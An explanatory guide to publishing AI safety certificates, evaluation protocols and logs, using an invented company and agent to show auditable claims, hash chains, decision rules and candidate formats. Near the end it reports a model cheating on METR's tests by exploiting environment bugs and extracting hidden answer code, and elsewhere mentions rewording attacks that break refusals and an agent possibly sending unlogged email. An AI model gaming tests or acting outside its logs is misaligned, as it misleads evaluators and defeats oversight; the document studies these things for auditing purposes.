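# Publishing AI safety certificates, logs and evaluation protocols: what to disclose, what to withhold and how to audit it

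## What certificates, logs and evaluation protocols are, and who needs them

AI developers make public claims about how safe their systems are, for example that a model refuses certain requests or that staff tested it thoroughly before release. People outside the company usually cannot see the evidence for these claims. Safety certificates, evaluation protocols and logs are documents that developers can use to share that evidence.

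A certificate is a signed, structured statement that a named system met a named requirement, together with the evidence for that finding and the conditions under which it holds. An evaluation protocol contains the full instructions for a test: which system, which tasks and settings, how many runs, how to score the answers, and what result justifies what conclusion. A log is a time-ordered record of what a system did, or of what somebody did to it. The certificate is usually the shortest of the three and depends on the other two. Somebody who doubts a number in it needs the protocol to learn how the tester arrived at it, and the log to check that the test followed the protocol.

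### One claim and three documents

Take an invented company, Tarnwick, that sells an office assistant called Desk. Desk is an AI agent, meaning a language model with access to tools, so that it can send emails and run code as well as write text. Tarnwick makes two claims on its website: Desk refuses to write malicious software, and Tarnwick logs every action that Desk takes. (Tarnwick's figures below are as invented as the company.)

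An outsider who has only those two sentences can open an account and ask Desk for malicious software. Ten refusals would be weak evidence, since a cleverer request might have worked. If Desk complies once, Tarnwick can reply that the program wasn't really malicious, that the fault belonged to last month's version, or that "refuses" never meant "always refuses". The logging claim is even harder to check, because a customer sees the emails Desk sends but never sees the log. According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a claim like "our agent is safe" fails before anyone opens a record, because nobody has specified the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, or the rule for deciding whether the claim holds.

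Now Tarnwick publishes a certificate. It covers version 3.2 of Desk and version 4 of Tarnwick's policy on malicious software. In September 2026, Desk refused 396 of 400 test requests (99%), above the required 98%. The certificate lapses when Tarnwick changes the model or its standing instructions. A customer can check whether her version of Desk is the one certified, and object if Tarnwick changes the model but keeps advertising the 99%. She still can't tell from the certificate whether the 400 requests were hard.

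Some researchers would put more into the certificate. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) compares it to the calibration certificate that comes with a measuring instrument. The paper's example certificate, for a system of two linked steps, gives a compliance score of 0.808, a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847, the method and random seeds, and a deadline for remeasurement ninety days after issue. A buyer who requires a score of 0.75 can accept the system because the whole interval is above 0.75, but one who requires 0.80 can't be sure and should look further. The certificate also gives the slightly narrower interval, 0.773 to 0.843, that results from treating the errors of the two steps as unrelated. A buyer who requires 0.77 can therefore see that the whole interval is above her requirement only under that assumption.

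Under Tarnwick's protocol, the tester sent each request three times and counted it as refused if Desk refused at least twice, so the 99% can include requests that Desk refused only twice. The rule is defensible because single answers vary, but a person who wants malicious software will ask again after a refusal.

A protocol also lets a researcher repeat the test, provided it includes the requests. Zhao gives a small example from a benchmark that scores methods for spotting agents with more privileges than their task needs. With every software version fixed, a script reproduced the benchmark's published output byte for byte. Because the benchmark is Zhao's own, the rerun is evidence only that the result is repeatable. The overall score also hid large differences between data sources. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, but its scores on individual sources ranged from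 0.411 to 0.961, and on two of the six sources a trivial rule that flags every agent did slightly better.

The test log holds all 1,200 of Desk's answers, so anyone who has it can recount the passes. Desk refused twice and complied once on 24 of the 396 requests that passed. If a pass took three refusals, the same answers would give Desk a score of 372 out of 400, or 93%, which misses the requirement.

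The relevant record for the claim about logging is the log Desk writes as it works, which has an entry for each action with details such as the time, the tool and the recipient of an email. The log is decent evidence about the emails it lists, but no evidence about any that Desk sent without writing an entry. Zhao constructs a teaching case in which an agent's log passes its cryptographic checks and contains three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway (the server that all outgoing mail must pass through) recorded four from the same account. Zhao leaves open whether the agent sent the fourth, since a member of staff may have used the account.

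A log can have integrity, meaning nobody has changed it since it was written, but lack completeness, meaning it records every event it should. Testing completeness requires a second writer, a party or component outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events. For Zhao, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it, so the firm's own mail gateway can serve as the second writer if a different team runs the gateway.

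### Where the approach comes from

The idea of building AI oversight around checkable claims owes much to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that grew out of an April 2019 workshop. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the organisations followed them. The report compares AI with air travel, where passengers' trust rests on the technologies, laws and institutions around airline safety and has little to do with manufacturers' publicity.

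Brundage and colleagues asked developers for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. The ten mechanisms they recommended to support such claims included third-party auditing and audit trails, which are traceable logs of the steps in a system's operation and perhaps also its design and testing. Neither mechanism was mature for AI in 2020. Nuclear power and other industries had detailed standards for audit trails, but AI had no equivalent. Brundage and colleagues also complained that claims about AI development were often too vague to assess with public information, and Tarnwick's website has roughly the same problem.

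Accountants have worked on the same problem for longer, in what they call assurance engagements. *The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes the three parties to an engagement: a responsible party who answers for some information, a practitioner who examines it, and the intended users who will rely on the practitioner's conclusion. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is a national edition of the international standard for assurance engagements other than audits of past financial information. Under this standard, a practitioner may accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable, the intended users have access to them, and the practitioner expects to be able to obtain the evidence.

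In Tarnwick's case, an auditor can start from version 4 of the policy if Desk's customers can read it too, but not from "Desk refuses to write malicious software", because she and Tarnwick may disagree about what is malicious. If Tarnwick will not let her see the working log or the mail gateway's records, she should not accept its word for the logging claim. She should decline to audit that claim unless a law obliges her to take it on.

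The standard also distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gives an opinion on how the subject measures up against the criteria. Limited assurance requires less work, and the practitioner reports only whether anything came to her attention that suggests a material misstatement. A press release saying "an auditor found no problems" could describe either. Zhao adapts the preconditions to AI agents but borrows only their structure, leaving out sampling, materiality and the auditor's independence, so passing Zhao's test does not by itself give a claim an assurance opinion.

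### Who needs to see what

A hospital that is thinking of buying Desk needs the certificate first, and then answers from the vendor. Zhao suggests asking who writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it. If the vendor advertises tamper-proof logs, the hospital can ask which record the agent does not write. If the vendor quotes a test score, it can ask what the score was on each data source and how a trivial method scored. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a signed certificate that the computers of hospitals, ports and insurers could query to determine whether a system may legally run. Conditions such as a mandatory human veto would then have to be written in a form that software can check, rather than in prose.

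Regulators need logs most after something has gone wrong. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues opened with several questions, including whether a regulator could trace the steps that led to an accident with a self-driving car. That requires the log for the period leading up to the accident. The certificate is less useful to the regulator, though it shows what the company had promised. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether because the risks are so poorly characterised, and argues that audits could supply the standardised data insurers need to set a price.

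The auditor needs the most: the test requests and Desk's answers, the working log, the second writer's record, and an agreement with Tarnwick on the decision rule before she looks at any of it. Most of the public will read none of this and need only a short conclusion and the name of somebody independent who has seen the rest. Developers write these documents but also read them, since each would like to know that its competitors aren't skimping on safety.

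### A format, the evidence and private access

Companies can be "transparent" about safety in ways that give outsiders very different things, and the word hides the difference.

Tarnwick might publish a schema, which lists the fields in its certificates and gives the meaning and format of each. *Position* (2026) proposes one called AI Risk Manifest, with fields for a system's identity and intended use, its risk tier, its test metrics and the controls around it. The paper fills in these fields for an imaginary résumé-screening system. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) argue that the EU AI Act and the main voluntary frameworks set out what organisations should assure but provide no executable format for doing it. They propose reusing OSCAL, a format from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that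 is already used for cybersecurity compliance, and they tried it on a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging system.

A shared format lets software compare two companies' certificates and makes empty fields easy to spot. But the format itself contains no evidence about Desk, and a false number in the right format will pass an automatic format check.

Publishing the filled-in certificate, protocol and test log is a bigger step because anyone can then recount the refusals, including critics Tarnwick would never have invited to check them.

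Tarnwick could instead show the evidence to an auditor in private and publish only the auditor's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues argued for this approach in 2026. They argue that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They would have auditors work from non-public material and publish a summary or redacted version, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations whose business is assessing AI systems, so they may have an interest in the proposal, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The drawback is that nobody outside can repeat the count, so readers have to rely on the auditor's competence and independence.

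### Hashes, signatures and hash chains

A few cryptographic tools keep turning up in certificates and logs. None of them requires any mathematics to use.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often called the file's fingerprint. NIST requires that, for an approved function, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given string, or two different inputs that produce the same string. The common function SHA-256 always gives 256 bits, as IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains, and changing a single bit of the input gives a very different result. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

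A digital signature ties a document to whoever holds a secret key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, it assures the reader that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. If Tarnwick signs its certificate and someone then changes 396 to 398, the signature check fails. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, so Tarnwick cannot easily deny later that it made the statement. The signature does not make the statement true, because Tarnwick could have signed a certificate that already contained the wrong figure.

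In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if Tarnwick edits entry 5, the hash stored in entry 6 no longer matches. Tarnwick could hide the edit by also rewriting entry 6 and everything after it, so the chain protects the log only if someone outside Tarnwick holds a copy of a later hash. Even then, the hashes would all match if Desk had never logged the fourth email, because the chain protects only what Desk wrote down.

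### Why not publish everything

Even if outsiders can check a claim only with detailed evidence, Tarnwick can do harm by publishing all of it. In the test, 28 of the 400 requests got Desk to produce malicious software at least once, and attackers could use a list of those 28 as instructions. If the other 372 are published, they may end up in the training data of Desk's next version, and a 99% result for that version would then mean very little. The working log is full of customers' emails, and competitors would want to copy Desk's standing instructions.

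Brundage and colleagues accepted in 2020 that developers have justifiable concerns about commercial secrets, personal information and misuse, but warned that these concerns can also lead companies to evade scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues note in a later report that by 2026 some developers were explicitly withholding details of how their systems might contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear harm. Withholding them seems reasonable, but an outsider who is told that information can't be released for security reasons cannot tell whether it is dangerous or just embarrassing to the developer.

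Tarnwick can publish a hash of its file of 400 requests today (called a commitment). An auditor who receives the file next year can then confirm that it is the same one, but she can't tell from the hash whether the requests were any good. Some of the most useful evidence isn't sensitive. Tarnwick could publish both the 93% and the 99%, with the counting rule for each, without revealing any of the requests.

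## Writing a safety claim and a certificate that can be checked

A certificate is only as clear as the claim it contains, so Tarnwick has to start with the safety claims on its website. Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and their writers, and a decision rule, all of which are missing from "our agent is safe". The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

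Suppose Tarnwick backed the claim "Desk is safe" by giving an auditor all its logs, and she found that Desk once emailed a payroll file to the wrong Mr Smith. Tarnwick could call that a privacy problem, a user's mistake or an ordinary bug, and nothing in the claim would let her show that it made Desk unsafe. More records wouldn't help, because she would still have no definition of "safe" to check them against.

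### Rewriting a website claim

The claim "Desk refuses to write malicious software" is a better start because it names a behaviour. Tarnwick can make it auditable in four steps.

The claim first has to define "malicious" by citing a specific version of Tarnwick's policy. Suppose a network administrator asks Desk for a program that scans her company's machines for weak points. Attackers use the same kind of program. If version 4 of the policy allows scanners and version 5 forbids them, giving her the program is acceptable under version 4 but a failure under version 5.

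The claim also needs to specify the actions and the period it covers. The sentence on the website covers every conversation with every customer, indefinitely, and Tarnwick cannot check that. Tarnwick can check a much narrower claim about the 400 test requests, each sent three times to version 3.2 of Desk in September 2026.

The records are the file of requests, the log of Desk's 1,200 answers, and the sheet where graders marked whether each answer was a refusal. Tarnwick's test team wrote the requests and graded the answers. The harness, the software that sent the requests, recorded the answers in the log. An auditor who gets all three records can regrade every answer, but she can't tell whether Tarnwick ran the test five times and kept the best log, because they all come from Tarnwick.

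The last part is the decision rule. As before, a request passes if the model refuses it in at least two of three attempts, and the claim holds if at least 392 of the 400 requests (98%) pass. Tarnwick must fix this rule before the test, because anyone who has seen the answers could pick a rule that gives the result they want. For example, the same answers would fail if a request needed three refusals to pass.

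The complete claim is: "In September 2026, Desk 3.2 refused at least 392 of the 400 requests in test file MS-400, under version 4 of our malicious-software policy, counting a request as refused if Desk refused it in at least two of three attempts."

Zhao's own example narrows in a similar way. "A person approves every external email" becomes a claim only about emails with attachments that one agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, under version 3 of a policy called P-7. One approval may also cover a batch of documents. Zhao advises companies to write the auditable form before they publish a claim and to keep the completed worksheet with it, so that readers can see how much the wording has narrowed. Without the worksheet, a company could pass an audit on the narrow claim and keep advertising the broad one.

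### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one of those actions broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and if each of those actions met the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the record that would have settled it.

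In the email example, policy P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a permission before the email goes out. A separate authorisation server issues these permissions, which must name the recipient and the attachment. On 6 March the agent emailed a document to a press address. Its chat window had logged a click on "confirm", but the server's log, which was complete for the period, held no matching permission. That one email contradicts the claim for the whole of March. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration. The surviving records contain no permission, but somebody may have granted one, so an auditor would be wrong to report a violation. Zhao would have her return "undecidable" and report the lost log as a separate fault.

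One well-documented exception is enough to contradict a claim, but supporting it requires evidence that no unrecorded violations occurred. Zhao proves this within a simple model. If two possible histories of March would leave the auditor with identical records, and the claim is true in one but false in the other, she can't soundly answer either "supported" or "contradicted". She is in this position if she has only the agent's own log and it shows no violation, since the agent may have left out an action that broke the policy. Nobody can therefore support Tarnwick's claim to log every action without a second writer's record.

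If the malicious-software sentence means that Desk never writes such software, Tarnwick's test log contradicts it, because 28 of the 400 requests succeeded at least once. The rewritten claim sets a rate that requires 392 refusals, so the 396 refusals support it. If Tarnwick had lost the answers to eight of the refused requests, the auditor could have confirmed only that there were between 388 and 396 refusals, and she couldn't have decided whether the claim was true. If Tarnwick had lost only four, she could have confirmed 392 refusals, and the claim would still be supported.

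A company may be tempted to present "undecidable" as "no violation found". Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't show whether a violation occurred. A buyer has good reason to make the company bear it, because the company chose what to record. Zhao constructed the email case for teaching and hasn't tested the method on real audits. Zhao says a proper test would involve planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reached the wrong verdict.

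### The certificate, field by field

Tarnwick can now put the claim into a certificate. The example below is invented, and the dots stand for omitted characters.

```json
{
  "certificate_id": "TW-2026-014",
  "system": {
    "name": "Desk",
    "version": "3.2",
    "model_hash": "sha256:9c41...e07b",
    "instructions_hash": "sha256:51fa...2d90",
    "filter_version": "1.8",
    "tools": ["email 2.0", "code_runner 1.4"]
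  },
  "claim": "Desk refused at least 392 of the 400 requests in MS-400",
  "policy": {
    "name": "Malicious software",
    "version": "4",
    "hash": "sha256:c7d2...18aa"
  },
  "protocol": {
    "id": "MS-400-protocol",
    "version": "2",
    "hash": "sha256:0be6...f431"
  },
  "evidence": {
    "requests": "sha256:77e0...5c19",
    "test_log": "sha256:e3b8...906d",
    "grades": "sha256:2a5f...bb74"
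  },
  "result": {
    "refused": 396,
    "total": 400,
    "interval_95": [0.975, 0.996],
    "interval_method": "Wilson",
    "verdict": "supported"
  },
  "issuer": {
    "name": "Tarnwick",
    "relation_to_system": "developer",
    "test_run_by": "Tarnwick staff",
    "outside_review": "none"
  },
  "valid_while": [
    "model, instructions, filter and tools match the system block",
    "policy version 4 is in force"
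  ],
  "issued": "2026-10-01",
  "expires": "2026-12-30",
  "revocation_register": "Tarnwick certificate register, entry 14",
  "redactions": [
    {
      "item": "requests, answers and grades",
      "reason": "could help attackers",
      "available_to": "auditors under a confidentiality agreement"
    }
  ],
  "signature": "ed25519:84c0...d35e"
}
```

The system block is long because "Desk 3.2" is the name of a product with several parts: the model, the standing instructions, a filter that screens requests and answers, and the tools. If the certificate gave only the model's hash, Tarnwick could switch off the filter and the certificate would still seem to fit. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a reader has to verify both that the claims hold and that the certificate belongs to the agent she is dealing with. They treat each running copy, with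 its own user, tools and memory, as a separate instance, because copies of one model can behave differently. A customer who adds her own instructions to Desk is therefore using a system that Tarnwick never tested.

If the policy version were missing, Tarnwick could loosen the policy next spring and still claim the 99%. Without the policy's hash, it could edit the text and go on calling it version 4. Without the protocol reference, readers couldn't tell whether a pass took two refusals or three. The evidence hashes stop Tarnwick from giving next year's auditor an easier set of requests than the one Tarnwick used.

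The certificate needs to give a confidence interval with the result. For 396 refusals in 400 requests, Wilson's standard formula gives a 95% interval from 97.5% to 99.6%. The interval allows for chance in which requests ended up in the test, but it assumes that the 400 resemble the requests people will actually make. Because the bottom of the interval is below 98%, Desk fails if the decision rule requires the whole interval to be above 98%. It passes if the rule applies only to the 400 tested requests. A buyer who cares about the requests that Tarnwick didn't try couldn't learn this from a certificate that gave only "99%, pass".

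The issuer block shows that Tarnwick signed this certificate and that its own staff ran the test. Without it, a reader could mistake the document for an outsider's finding. An outside issuer isn't automatically better. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later renamed TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy practices. It claimed to verify their privacy policies but often made no checks. They also cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that sites with the certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because a seal was most useful to sites with the most to hide. Chan and colleagues suggest supervising issuers and requiring them to disclose how they work. The protocol reference and evidence hashes in the certificate at least identify material that a suspicious reader can request from the issuer.

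The redactions field lists what Tarnwick withheld, why, and who can still see it. Without this field, a reader who couldn't find the test log would not know whether Tarnwick had withheld it or never kept one.

### When a certificate stops being valid

Tarnwick's certificate expires on 30 December 2026 at the latest. It lapses earlier if any of its validity conditions, the stated facts that must stay true, becomes false. Tarnwick can also revoke it.

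The certificate should end if Tarnwick changes Desk's filter or tools, as well as its model or standing instructions. The earlier, simpler version covered only the model and the instructions. If Tarnwick loosens the filter because customers complain that Desk refuses harmless code, some of the 396 refused requests may get through, even though the model and instructions haven't changed. If Tarnwick gives Desk a web browser, Desk might answer a request for malicious software by fetching a finished program instead of writing one. The September test didn't cover this because Desk had no browser then. A stricter filter or a safer model should also end the certificate, because the 99% was measured on the old Desk and would probably be too low for the new one.

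Tarnwick can repeat its test of 1,200 answers every time it changes something. Under strict conditions, a developer that changes its product every week, and whose test takes experts several weeks, would almost never hold a valid certificate. It could list in advance the changes that don't matter, such as new colours in the interface, and repeat a smaller test for the others. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes revoking a certificate when the system changes "beyond its approved scope". That scope is hard to write, because it has to allow trivial changes while excluding ones like the loosened filter.

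Even if Tarnwick changes nothing, the test result becomes less reliable over time. People who want malicious software share tricks with each other, and the test file contains only those its authors knew in September. Chan and colleagues note that claims about an agent's future behaviour could become outdated the longer it operates. Tarnwick chose ninety days, but its test provides no reason to prefer that to sixty or two hundred.

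*AI Deployment Authorisation* lists grounds for revoking a certificate, which include serious incidents, evidence that turns out to be wrong or incomplete, and new thresholds from a regulator. The customer's copy of the file doesn't change when Tarnwick revokes the certificate, so she needs a register where she can check whether it is still valid. The paper proposes transparency logs, which are public registers where nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. Tarnwick keeps its own register and has an obvious reason to delay revoking its own certificate.

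She also can't see which filter is running today. Zhao checks that a deployed agent is the one its developer documented by comparing identifiers in the record of each run with the versions in force. The identifiers cover the model, the tool definitions and controls such as approval steps. Desk could likewise write "filter 1.8" into every log entry. If it doesn't, or if the customer never sees the log, she depends on Tarnwick to announce its changes.

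### Proofs, test results and opinions

The word "certificate" can refer to a signed test result, an auditor's opinion or a mathematical proof, and these don't establish the same thing.

Tarnwick's certificate is a signed test result. If the records are accurate, it shows that Desk gave certain answers to certain requests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also gives the example of a car that drives itself for a million miles without needing its test driver. Its failure rate is probably less than one per million miles, but only while conditions on the road stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars.

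An auditor's opinion is her judgement of the evidence against agreed criteria. It can cover things a score leaves out, such as whether the 400 requests were hard enough or the graders were lenient. Its value depends on the auditor and the level of assurance she gives.

The strongest kind of certificate is a proof. Guaranteed safe AI, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. One of their examples is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification is that the Rust program does the same thing as the C program and is free of listed kinds of security hole. The world model consists of the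 inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A proof covers all such inputs, including those nobody thought to test, and another person can check it with a short program even if finding it took enormous effort.

The proof shows only that the system meets its specification in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that, in a simple case where the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, and about 90% if ε is one in ten thousand. A certificate that contained the proof but not the world model and its likely errors would therefore leave out what a reader most needs to examine.

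Critics of this programme object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This seems right, but an explicit assumption can still be false, and they concede that human behaviour is especially difficult to model.

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. A standard set of tests is at level 2, which is roughly where Tarnwick's 400 requests belong. They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Tarnwick can't reach that level for the claim "Desk refuses to write malicious software", because nobody has a formal definition of malicious software that would settle the case of the network administrator. It might reach it for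 a narrower claim. If all of Desk's emails pass through a simple program that blocks any recipient outside an approved list, Tarnwick could try to prove that the program never lets an email through to any other address. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that such proofs took highly specialised labour even for simple properties of ordinary software, and they hoped that AI systems would take over much of it.

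Chan and colleagues argue that a certificate should claim only what anyone can feasibly know about an agent in the current state of the science, because claiming more will give people a false sense of security. They doubt, for example, that anybody can give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. Suitable claims, in their view, include which tools an agent can access and how much autonomy its users have authorised. Tarnwick can establish both for Desk by inspection. By this standard, the certificate can report the 396 refusals but should not claim that Desk will never write malicious software.

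### Four candidate formats

Tarnwick devised its own certificate fields. If every developer did that, a hospital comparing ten office assistants would have to read ten certificate formats, so several groups have proposed common ones.

OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is already used for cloud security, but not for AI. According to Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for the US government, requires it. They propose an extension for AI, with working open-source software, that adds 16 properties to each control. Some properties define the check by specifying the metric, the comparison and the threshold. Others determine whether a failure stops the process, raises a warning or is only logged. Another is for justifying the threshold, and it would improve Tarnwick's certificate, which has no explanation of why 98% is enough.

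They tried the extension on two systems. For the credit-scoring model, they ran five checks on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. The check comparing outcomes across age groups gave a ratio of 0.286, below the required 0.50, so the software recorded a failure and opened a repair item. The same check for gender passed, with a ratio of 0.818 against a required 0.80. But the paper also gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would have failed. It doesn't explain the difference. The software had validated the results file against the official schema, but schema validation can't detect this kind of discrepancy. Readers can notice it only because the paper includes the underlying rates.

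The second system marks out organs and other structures in CT scans. The paper reports 37 rows of results for it but doesn't print the scores. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues leave language models to future work, so we can't assume that the format suits a product like Desk. The lead author founded the company that maintains the software.

The certificate in *AI Deployment Authorisation* is meant to license one use in one place. It contains the deployment's identifier and scope, the policy version, the outcome with any conditions, a hash of the evidence package, an expiry date and the revocation status. The outcome depends on five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability, and a system must reach the threshold on every one. Where safety is critical, the lower bound of each score's confidence interval must also clear the threshold, a requirement that Desk's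 refusal rate would fail.

The scores need work because the paper defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet its scheme approves systems whose risk score is high enough. A high score presumably means low risk, but an issuer who took the definition literally would license the most dangerous systems. The paper is a single author's proposal, in which insurers would adopt the scheme first, in 2026 and 2027.

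In *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose the AI Risk Manifest and illustrate it with the imaginary résumé screener. Its strengths are a fingerprint of the model, a list of prohibited uses and a plan for monitoring after release. They want issuers to revoke a certificate when monitoring figures differ from the certified values. Their example has an issue date and a placeholder for a signature, but no expiry date or revocation field, so a buyer who received it in 2028 couldn't tell from the file whether it was still valid. It also gives a score of 0.93 for resisting prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a system reads) without the number of attempts or an uncertainty interval.

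This format, too, is only a proposal. Wasi and colleagues hope that large public buyers will start to demand such files within one to two years. They cite as a precedent the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which spread through a US executive order and purchasing rules. This suggests that a format can spread through contracts, but a list of components is much easier to verify than a claim about behaviour.

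The fourth candidate is NIST AI 300-1, a set of draft templates from a government body, published in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). NIST released the draft in July 2026 and accepted comments until 16 September for the next revision, which may be the final one. The draft isn't a standard yet, but NIST plans to submit the final version to an organisation that develops standards, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

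The templates cover datasets and models. Systems were originally a possible part of the scope, but NIST proposed to narrow it, according to a footnote in its *Extended Outline* (2025). The 2026 draft, as quoted by Zhao, leaves whole systems "to future work". The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objected to the exclusion, arguing that many of the most significant risks arise from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

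Desk is a fair example of what the group had in mind. Its refusals depend on the model, the instructions and the filter together, and the loosened filter would not change the model's documentation. Zhao similarly complains that the templates have no defined field for the approval steps and execution rules that determine whether an agent's action goes ahead. The draft does let profiles, which are versions for particular uses, add fields to the base templates, but not change them. If the draft keeps this scope, Tarnwick could use the NIST template for its model but would still need its own certificate's system block and validity conditions to cover Desk.

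## Writing an evaluation protocol that others can rerun

Tarnwick's certificate contains the hash of a test protocol, and a sceptical customer will want to see the protocol itself. She should be able to give it to a competent stranger with access to Desk and get a result that differs from Tarnwick's only by chance. Such a protocol is hard to write because testers make many small choices without noticing them, and some of those choices can determine the result.

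### What the protocol has to fix

Here is a shortened version of Tarnwick's protocol, as invented as the company. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.)

| Setting | Tarnwick's entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Desk 3.2, with filter 1.8 switched on | Desk without its filter is a different system |
| Harness | Test harness 2.1, with a new conversation for each request | Earlier messages can change an answer |
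| Prompting effort | Each request exactly as written in MS-400, with no follow-up | A persistent user may succeed where a single request fails |
| Tools | Email 2.0 and code runner 1.4 | Desk may behave differently when it can run code |
| Budget | 20,000 tokens and ten minutes per answer | An answer that runs out of time can look like a refusal |
| Number of runs | Three per request | Answers vary between attempts |
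| Exclusions | Repeat a request only if the server fails before Desk answers | Testers could drop awkward results |
| Grader | Two members of staff with a written guide; a third settles disagreements | A lenient grader raises the score |
| Baseline | None | Readers can't tell whether 99% is impressive |
| Decision rule | At least 392 of 400 requests must pass, with two refusals in three for a pass | Anyone who has seen the answers can find a rule that gives a pass |
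| Stopping rule | Stop after 1,200 answers, whatever they are | Testers could stop at a lucky moment |

Which safeguards should be on during a test depends on the claim being tested. Tarnwick's claim is about the product, so the filter stays on. Testing what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model requires turning the filter off. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it both the final model and a "railfree" version. A report on such a test has to state which version produced each number.

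Prompting effort means how hard the tester tries to get the behaviour. Tarnwick's testers didn't try very hard, since they sent each request in only one wording. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which slight rewording made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%. If rewording broke even 5% of Desk's refusals, about 376 of the 400 requests (94%) would pass, and Desk would miss its 98%.

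Exclusions look harmless and aren't. Suppose only 390 of the 400 requests had passed, which is 97.5% and a failure. If Tarnwick then decided that three of the ten failed requests were "ambiguous" and removed them, the score would be 390 out of 397, or 98.2%, and Desk would pass. The same goes for unfinished answers. If Desk writes half of a malicious program before its ten minutes run out, the grading guide has to settle beforehand whether that counts as a refusal. (It shouldn't.)

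The empty baseline is a gap, since Zhao advises buyers to ask how a trivial method scored. For a refusal test, the trivial method is a program that refuses everything, which would score 400 out of 400 and beat Desk. This doesn't undermine Tarnwick's safety claim, but a buyer also wants to know that Desk still does its job. The next version of the protocol should therefore add some harmless requests and report how many Desk refuses.

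### One test, three results

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a recent example of a single scoring rule deciding a result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

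METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. Under that rule, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. When it discarded the attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

None of these treatments is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been blocked. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do, and real work seldom comes with an answer to copy. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

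METR had its usual rule before it tested Sol, so nobody can accuse it of choosing 11.3 hours to suit a conclusion, but it doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know how little weight METR gave it.

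METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. A protocol should therefore give the exact text the model received, including any instruction not to exploit bugs.

### One model, two harnesses

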